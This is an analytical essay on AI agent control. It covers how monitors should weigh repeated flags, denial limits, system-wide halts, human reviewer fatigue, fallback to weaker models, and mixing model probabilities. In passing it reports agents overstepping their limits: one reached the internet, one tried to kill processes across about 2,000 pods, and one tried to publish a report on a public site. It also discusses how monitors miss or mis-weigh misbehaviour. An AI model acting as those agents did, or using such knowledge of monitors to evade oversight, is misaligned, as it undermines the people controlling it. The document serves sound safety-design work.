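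In the running example, the odds start at 20 to 9,980, or about 0.002. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to 0.18, which is a probability of 15%. If the second flag is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, and the probability rises to 94%.

But suppose the first flag was wrong because the monitor lacked the information that the server holds only scratch copies. It still lacks it when it examines the second command. If it flags the second command 30% of the time in a harmless case like this one and 90% of the time in a harmful one, the second flag is only three times as likely in the harmful case, and the probability of harm rises to just 35%.

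| Flags in a row | Independent | Correlated (each later flag 3 times likelier under harm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 94% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 62% |

Real flags seem closer to the right-hand column. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the monitor lacks context. After several blocks in a project with no list of trusted destinations, Claude Code offers to draft one. This is a sensible response to correlated flags because it fixes the monitor without interfering with the agent.

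With a threshold of 37.5%, the system should carry on after one flag and end the session after two independent ones. If the flags are correlated, two fall just short of the threshold and a third goes well past it. Both Claude Code and Codex stop after three denials in a row, which suits the correlated case. This match is partly luck, because the 37.5% threshold assumes that an hour of unfinished work is at stake. If ten minutes are at stake, the threshold is about 9% and one flag is enough to end the session. If ten hours are at stake, the threshold is about 86% and the system should wait for a fifth correlated flag.

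Correlation between false flags also affects how often the limit stops a harmless session. If false flags are independent and occur on 0.4% of actions, three in a row would occur in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. If each false flag has a 30% chance of leading to another when the agent retries, this happens in about 7% of such sessions. Stopping to ask the user therefore disrupts harmless sessions much less than terminating the process, although users can miss dangerous actions. In Anthropic's study, paid testers caught under 14% of dangerous commands.

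Each product's second limit counts denials even when they aren't consecutive. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with no real problems will reach Claude Code's limit of twenty denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex's limit is ten denials in the last 50 reviews, counting only reviews since the user's last message. Even a long run of ordinary work is very unlikely to reach that 20% denial rate.

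In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials to zero. This gives too much weight to a single harmless action. Suppose an agent with a harmful goal makes one harmful proposal in every ten actions, and the rest are harmless. An unflagged action is only about 9% less likely from this agent than from a harmless one, while a flag is about ten times as likely, so it takes about 24 unflagged actions to offset one flag. Counting denials over the last 50 reviews matches this weighting much better than resetting the count after every approval.

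If the monitor times out without giving a verdict, blocking the action is prudent. But a timeout is about equally likely whether or not the action was harmful, so it shouldn't change the estimated odds that the action was harmful. Claude Code denies an action that gets no verdict but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials. Codex informs its agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

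Counting flags fails when each step looks acceptable and only the whole sequence is harmful, because no step is flagged. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the entire session as it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

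A false alarm does less harm when it pauses the session than when it ends it, because the user loses waiting time but keeps the work. In the formula, S changes from an hour to however long the user takes to look. This may be two minutes for someone at the keyboard, but it could be the whole night for someone who left the agent running overnight.

### Halting everything at once

The largest block stops all of a model's work across an organisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for its most capable models from training to release, including monitoring and the power to stop a job. For research work, the mechanism is a central system called Control Room. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

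An ordinary flag is not enough reason to halt the whole system. If 1,000 sessions run at once, each with 200 harmless actions that get reviewed, a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces 800 false flags. If any one of them halted the system, it would stop 999 unrelated sessions. The loss from a false alarm grows with the amount of other work in progress, so a system-wide halt requires stronger evidence or much greater possible harm.

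Halting every session can be justified because sessions share causes of failure. If one agent gets out of its sandbox through a fault in the network settings, every other agent behind the same settings could do so too, and copies of the same model are likely to behave alike. One confirmed breach is therefore evidence about all the sessions, even though correlation between flags within a single session is a reason to discount the second flag. Ending only the flagged session would leave the other agents able to exploit the same fault.

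Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The limits on denials, by contrast, let an agent continue until enough flags have accumulated. The difference makes sense if a breach could do vastly more harm than a pause. If a breach is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the basic threshold for pausing is about a 1% probability of a breach, and half an hour of inconclusive checking will rarely bring the probability below that.

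A rule for deciding whether to stop a session is no use if the stop fails. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) describes such a failure on 20 September, before OpenAI introduced the new system. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the internet, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

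The delay includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide to stop and carry out the stop, and the 35 seconds cover only the last of these. If detection had still taken 12 minutes and the decision the full 30, the September run would have ended after about 43 minutes instead of roughly 160. An automatic trigger also removes most of the time spent deciding. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document.

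According to the same report, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores its permission checks briefly before renewing them, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too. Claude Code likewise denies an action that has no verdict, but there a technical fault blocks only one command. An ordinary Control Room outage halts all the research that depends on these models. The alternative would be to let powerful models run while nobody could stop them.

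Restarting takes longer than stopping. After the September case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, eleven days later, while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. After an earlier incident in July, it had paused all work in which models could run code or use tools with possible internet access, and then resumed it in stages. It restored a limited and more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume.

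### When stopping midway does harm

Everything above is based on the assumption that stopping does no harm beyond the lost work. This is true if the AI is stopped before it starts a deletion, but not if it is stopped partway through moving a database, as in the previous section.

Suppose the move takes five commands, and the monitor flags the third with a 15% probability of harm. Stopping there leaves the database unreadable, and the repair takes 300 minutes whether or not the flag was right. Letting the agent finish loses an average of 150 minutes (15% of 1,000). Finishing is better than stopping until the probability of harm reaches 30%, compared with 1% for a deletion, which can be blocked without leaving anything half-finished. If the agent can undo the first two commands in 20 minutes, undoing them is better than either. If the monitor had raised the same flag before the first command,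 a block would have lost 8.5 minutes on average. In this example, the timing of the check matters more than the choice between blocking and allowing.

A pause doesn't avoid the problem, because the database stays unreadable while the session waits for an answer. The best time to pause is before the first hard-to-reverse step, or after a step that leaves everything working.

Auto mode avoids stopping partway through a series of commands when the agent joins them into a single line. The monitor treats the whole chain as one action, so if it blocks the chain, none of the commands run. When the agent issues commands one at a time, the monitor evaluates each separately and can still block one after earlier ones have run.

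Killing running programs can also do harm. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. They would have interrupted other people's work midway, as a careless system-wide halt also does.

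A halt can also stop too little. Cutting off a model's output prevents new commands, but it doesn't by itself end a script the agent has already launched. Someone has to stop the script separately if it is copying data to an outside server, though it may be better to let it finish if it is halfway through moving a database.

Blocking prevents little once the work is complete. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. A monitor can refuse the delegation before the subagent starts. When the subagent returns its results, the monitor reviews everything the subagent did and, if something looks wrong, attaches a security warning to the results before passing them on. Discarding the results would lose the useful work without undoing anything the subagent had already done.

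## Asking a human to decide

After three denials in a row, Claude Code and Codex stop and ask the user what to do. This helps only if the user has time to look at the action, enough context to judge it, enough attention left to notice what is wrong, and the power to refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause its workflow, revoke its access to tools and roll back what it has done. Even with these powers, refusing is often more work than approving. A developer can approve a command with one keystroke, but one who refuses it still has to finish the job some other way.

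### How much one reviewer can handle

The monitor in the running example raises 118 flags, 18 of them correct. At 2 minutes each, reviewing them takes one person nearly four hours. Without the monitor, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 333 hours. With only the quick filter from Claude Code's auto mode, reviewing the nearly 870 flags would take 29 hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the size of the human review queue as a factor in choosing the threshold.

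If the queue is too long, reviewers can keep up only by reading less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load per reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan tested this on 125 mostly difficult actions by coding agents. With C = 50, the safest policy was to escalate 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 39% through. No human took part and the decline in reliability was assumed, so the simulation shows that fatigue could make it less safe to escalate everything, but not how large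 the effect is.

If the same reviewer worked through all 118 flags, and the harmful actions were spread evenly among them, the reviewer would catch about 12 of the 18 harmful actions. Missing the other six would lose about 6,000 minutes, while blocking every flag loses only 1,000. Turan's system can only ask or allow, so it has to let some dangerous actions run to keep the reviewer fresh. A system that can also block does better by sending 50 flags to the reviewer and blocking the other 68. This loses about 680 minutes, 100 to review and the rest to wrong blocks.

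### What the reviewer can see

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

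*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why approval prompts need more context. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt contained.

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
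| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The adjusted estimate puts the last format 8 points ahead of the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 requests with each format. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, which gave volunteers good reason to be suspicious. Users who rarely see a dangerous request may well do worse.

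Poor prompts also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents working with files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

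### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

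The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many similar requests.

Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked and refused 6 of the 116 that it allowed. Adding such a reviewer after the monitor would therefore catch very little extra, and allowing the reviewer to overrule the monitor could let most of the blocked commands run.

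The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some may have approved a destructive command because they correctly assumed it couldn't hurt anyone. The prompt also looked like all the others. A user who is prompted only when an action is flagged, and is told what seems wrong, has more reason to look closely. The study doesn't measure how much better that user would do.

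Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

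People also miss things more often when they are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to reduce. Reviewing permission prompts is a different task from searching images, but harmful actions are even rarer in the running example, at 0.2% of all actions. They make up 15% of flagged actions, so a monitor may make reviewers more alert as well as save them time.

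*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing reviewers by inserting known failures into the approval queue and measuring how many they catch. Without such a test, a 99% approval rate could mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

### What a fallible reviewer costs

The earlier calculation for escalation assumed a reviewer who is always right. Now let q be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves, and r the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses:

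expected loss from asking = c + pqH + (1 − p)rB

As before, H is 1,000 minutes, B is 10 and c is 2. The table compares a perfect reviewer, a careful one with the error rates of Hossain and colleagues' best format, and a third, called "inattentive" here. The inattentive reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and never refuses a harmless one.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Ask, perfect | Ask, careful | Ask, inattentive |
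|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 45.2 |
| 15% | 150.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 39.5 | 131.6 |

At 5%, asking the inattentive reviewer is nearly as bad as allowing the action, and it isn't the best choice at any other probability either. With these losses, a reviewer has to catch at least 20% of harmful actions to ever be worth asking.

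The careful reviewer is the best choice only between about 0.5% and 2.6%, compared with 0.2% to 80% for the perfect reviewer. A typical flag in the running example, at 15%, is far above the careful reviewer's range. For such a flag, asking beats blocking only if the reviewer catches about 96% of harmful actions, and none of the groups in these experiments came close to that.

The result changes when wrongly blocking an action loses more time. Suppose the user needs the flagged action, a change to a production system, and wrongly blocking it loses 300 minutes instead of 10. At 15%, allowing the change loses 150 minutes on average, blocking it loses 255, and asking the careful reviewer loses only about 74. Human judgment is most useful when wrongly allowing an action and wrongly blocking it would both lose a lot of time.

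How the question is asked could also matter. Overriding a block in Claude Code takes more effort than leaving it in place, so a user who isn't paying attention gets the safe outcome by default. With an ordinary approval prompt, the easiest response is to let the command run.

### Asking less often, and about larger decisions

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they are careless, because if one action in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject even fewer. Their settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

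The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it usually comes before the agent has done anything that would need undoing. If the agent in the branch example had proposed to delete old branches "on your machine and on the shared server", the user could have corrected the misunderstanding in a few words. People can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% overstates the difference in attention, but it does show that users read plans.

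Approving a plan can't replace checking individual actions. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, a step nobody would have put in a plan. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide, so the user had one decision to make, about an obvious departure from the task.

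A long task may need more than one check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their errors, tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The mistakes were ordinary errors, but early checks should also help with dangerous actions.

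Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve or refuse every action and stopped 59.6% of the overreach. Another group was asked only about the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven that overreached, and stopped 53.9%.

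A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them later, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group stopped only about 40% of the overreach.

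Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Participants also stopped far more actions than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw plain-language descriptions and their sessions were short.

Some engineers reserve manual review for a few kinds of action. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much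 they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

### Does showing the score help?

Pilots and control-room operators dealt with false alarms long before AI agents existed. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, and the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

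When participants couldn't check whether an alarm was right, they soon learned to ignore unreliable alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When 10% of alarms were right, participants responded to only about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the experiment. When 70% or more were right, they responded to nearly all of them.

The problem almost disappeared when participants could check each container in about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct, they checked most alarms and made the right decision 98% of the time. Nearly doubling the time for a check changed little. Giving people an additional task brought back some of the problem, and three of the 12 participants in the 10% condition ignored nearly every alarm. The monitor in the running example is right 15% of the time, which is within the range of these experiments. A reviewer can work with such a monitor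 if checking is quick and reliable, but a developer in the middle of other work may start ignoring it.

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a problem is, usually by colour, instead of giving only a yes or no. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions in a study of 44 students. Each version gave 68 alerts for 100 containers, and the students had no other information.

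| Alarm system | Colour | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One warning level | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with one warning level than with a plain alarm, and fewer still with two. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, but students did not miss significantly fewer problems. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students with two warning levels ignored yellow warnings and acted on the rest, which would make adding the extra colour equivalent to raising the alarm's threshold.

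In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) found that a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold led to the fewest missed problems of any system they tested, even though the alarm itself missed more. A plausible explanation is that people obeyed the alarm because it was usually right when it sounded.

The benefit of likelihood alarms is also less clear in other settings. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) found no advantage over yes-or-no alarms when people could check each alert and the researchers made checking more burdensome. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Showing the score therefore seems to help mainly when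 the reviewer has no other information, and then mostly by preventing needless interventions, since the evidence that it helps people catch more harmful actions is weak.

Showing an agent's reviewer only a score could be harmful. The students ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, though 18% of them were right, a slightly higher share than in the running example. This was reasonable in the experiment, where both kinds of mistake lost two points. Ignoring such alerts would be disastrous when a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrong block. A prompt that describes a 5% chance of destroying two days of a colleague's work gives the reviewer a much better basis for deciding than the number alone.

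## Handing the work to another model, wholly or in part

When nobody has time to review a flagged action, the system can pass the task to another model. This fallback model is available at any hour, and its error rate doesn't rise as the queue grows, but it is usually worse at the task. The system can also use soft weighting to divide control between the original model and the fallback.

### What a full fallback costs

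The loss in usefulness is a simple product:

average loss of quality = share of tasks handed over × drop in quality on those tasks

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives rough values for both factors. Anthropic said the new safeguards passed work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. An Anthropic manager put the new model 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Even if those sessions ran entirely on Opus 4.8, the average loss across all sessions would be less than one point.

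Most users avoid this loss, but a virologist whose questions nearly all trigger the safeguard loses the full 10 to 20 points. The drop also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) compares that coding model with GPT-5.2, the older model that takes over some of its flagged requests. GPT-5.2 is about 1 point behind on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but 15 points behind on command-line tasks and 27 behind on operating a desktop computer.

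How long the fallback lasts can matter more than how often it happens. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, as the full check in Claude Code's auto mode does, and a session has 200 harmless actions. If the weaker model takes over only the flagged actions, it handles an average of 0.4% of the actions. If it instead keeps the session from the first flag to the end, it handles an average of 31%.

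Switching straight back to the original model may not work, because the text that triggered the fallback may trigger it again. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying.

### Security requests in Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it might route requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then classifies it as harmful, risky or acceptable. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 78% of the risky user prompts, but only 37% of its flags were correct. It caught 89% of the monitored model's risky responses, with 24% of its flags correct. OpenAI chose to catch more of the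 dangerous requests and accept more false alarms.

Test results are mixed on whether GPT-5.2 is a safe model to send these requests to. In OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 47%. But Irregular, a security company, found GPT-5.2 ahead on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% against 72%). Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an older model isn't weaker at everything, so a fallback that relies on the second model being less able needs evidence of this for the specific harm. Part of the protection also came from GPT-5.2 being slightly more likely to follow OpenAI's rules on cyber requests.

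Repeated flags have a much larger effect than single ones. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that they can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, and describes a user who was flagged while tidying up a user interface. The average loss is about 0.3 points if 2% of a developer's command-line tasks go to GPT-5.2, but 15 points if all of them do.

OpenAI's remedy is to check who is asking. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the owner or from someone planning a break-in. The text of the request can't show which, but an identity check adds information, so it can reduce false alarms without letting through more attacks.

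OpenAI has since changed these arrangements. *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a user forum thread, reports that those plans no longer include either model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI may tell the user that a request needs extra safety checks and let the user choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. Developers who use OpenAI's most cyber-capable models through its API aren't given a substitute model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, enough suspicious activity leads to errors and a temporary loss of access. If the developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's activity.

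### Biology requests in Claude

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. The fallback also adds little risk, because anyone can select Opus from the menu. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in areas where the classifiers trigger, so a malicious user with a flagged request gets roughly what they could already get from Opus. Blocking the request would therefore add little protection.

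This argument requires a fallback model that lacks the dangerous ability, and the right model differs by subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* sends most flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and most flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also sends offensive cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 but has no fallback for biology. Anthropic therefore seems to use the most capable model it trusts in each subject.

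The best of the weaker models can itself be too capable to serve as a safe fallback. On a protein-design test run without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, close to the 85.1% of Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore also sends flagged biology requests from Opus 5.5 to another model. As the main model improves and the fallback is kept weaker for safety, each false alarm causes a larger drop in response quality.

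Anthropic argues that if it had not handed almost all biology questions to another model at launch, it would have had to delay the new model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Harmless and dangerous biology are also hard to separate. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

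In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, listed harmless uses in detail and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. If the update removed only false alarms, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. For example, if 5 of every 100 fallbacks were correct before the update, those 5 would be among the 15 that remain, and the correct share would have risen from 5% to a third.

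This update removes most of the fallback's disadvantage for users with everyday health questions. A professional virologist gains much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Verified access for researchers addresses that problem, as it does in cybersecurity.

### When the model itself is the suspect

These products guard against malicious users. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that its cybersecurity preparations focused mainly on misuse, and that its monitoring of agents inside the company examined actions after they had run, which was too late to prevent harm.

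The cost argument for handing work to another model still applies when the suspect is a model rather than a user, but much of the safety argument doesn't. A malicious user can get Opus's help without being flagged, so giving them that help after a flag makes little difference. But if an agent was about to delete a colleague's branches and the fallback model deletes them instead, the colleague loses just as much.

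The fallback model also has to be less inclined to do harm, or too weak to do it. In tests, Anthropic found similarly low levels of misaligned behavior in Opus 4.8 and in Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore reduce the ability to cause harm much more than the inclination. A subject filter is also the wrong trigger for the switch, because deleting branches can be disastrous but has nothing to do with biology or hacking.

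Anthropic's fallback reruns the blocked request in the same conversation. This is fine if the only problem was the question, but a suspect agent may have left a bad plan or a damaged file in its unfinished work, and a weaker model might well build on it. The system could instead restart the fallback from the user's original request and an earlier copy of the files, though this would mean redoing work.

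Let D be the extra time that the fallback takes, and p₂ the probability that its own attempt does harm:

expected loss from fallback = D + p₂H

The flagged branch deletion has a 15% probability of harm, with H = 1000 minutes. Blocking it loses 8.5 minutes on average. If the fallback takes 3 extra minutes, it is better than blocking only when p₂ is below 0.55%. A trusted model could easily stay below that threshold on ordinary work but exceed it here because the user's request was vague.

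### Learning when to defer

In research on learning to defer, a program learns from past cases when to hand a new case to another model. It estimates how likely each model is to fail on the new case and hands it over when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of switching. The main model can be trained together with this rule, so that its training focuses on the cases it will keep.

A system that has only a suspicion score would hand over the actions with the highest scores. The next table, which uses invented probabilities and the same costs as before, shows why this can go wrong.

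| Proposed work | Agent does harm | Fallback does harm | Loss from allowing | Loss from blocking | Loss from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete branches after a vague request | 15% | 12% | 150 | 8.5 | 123 |
| Change file permissions | 5% | 0.2% | 50 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Edit encryption code | 0.5% | 4% | 5 | 10.0 | 43 |

The deletion has the highest score, but the fallback model is nearly as likely as the agent to get it wrong, so the system should block the deletion. The permissions change should go to the fallback, which rarely makes mistakes on that kind of task. The encryption code is safest with the agent, because the fallback is weaker and would probably introduce more bugs than it prevented.

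The probabilities in the fallback's column have to come from flagged tasks. If a team measures the fallback on all tasks, easy ones will dominate the average and make the handover look safer than it is.

The same reasoning applies to model cascades, which are used to save money. A cheap model tries each task and hands the uncertain ones to an expensive model. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per task, the expensive one costs 10, and the cheap one hands over a fifth of the tasks, the average cost is 3 cents per task instead of 10. The text-based agents in the ReDAct study worked this way, calling a larger model for uncertain steps.

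Safety fallbacks usually switch from a stronger model to a weaker one, and the user can end up paying for both. If one of Anthropic's classifiers stops Fable partway through an answer, the company charges for the input, the part already written, and, separately, the Opus answer. It gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the new model. Checking the request before the stronger model starts can avoid some of the extra cost, but it can't catch a problem that appears only in the answer.

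A team that distrusts its strongest model could have a trusted model try each task first, for safety as well as to save money. If the trusted model can finish 70% of the tasks alone, the suspect model works on only the other 30%. This gives the suspect model fewer chances to do harm, but it gets the hardest tasks, and the trusted model may not be able to check its work on them.

### Mixing two models' probabilities

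Soft weighting can combine the two models' probabilities in more than one way. Suppose there are only two actions, deleting the branches and asking the user. The agent gives deletion a probability of 0.6, and the trusted model gives it 0.01. With equal weights, a linear mix (the weighted average introduced earlier) gives deletion a probability of (0.6 + 0.01)/2 = 0.305.

A geometric mix multiplies the probabilities instead:

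P(a) = P_agent(a)^w × P_trusted(a)^(1 − w) / Z

The weight w is the agent's share of the influence, and Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. With w = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each probability. The deletion gets √(0.6 × 0.01), or 0.077, and asking the user gets √(0.4 × 0.99), or 0.629. Dividing both by their sum gives the deletion a probability of about 0.11.

| Trusted model's probability of deletion | Linear mix | Geometric mix |
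|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.3005 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The linear mix never gives the deletion a probability below 0.3, half of the agent's own probability, however low the trusted model's probability is. In the geometric mix, either model can nearly rule out an action by giving it a very low probability. To lower the deletion's probability to 0.11 with a linear mix, the system would have to cut the agent's weight from 50% to about 17%.

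The veto also suppresses good actions. If the agent finds a clever and harmless fix that the trusted model would almost never write, the geometric mix suppresses it just as it suppresses the deletion. Such fixes are a major reason to use the stronger model. A suspect agent can also veto cautious actions. If the trusted model gives asking the user a probability of 0.9 and the agent gives it 0.001, the linear mix asks 45% of the time and the geometric mix only 9%.

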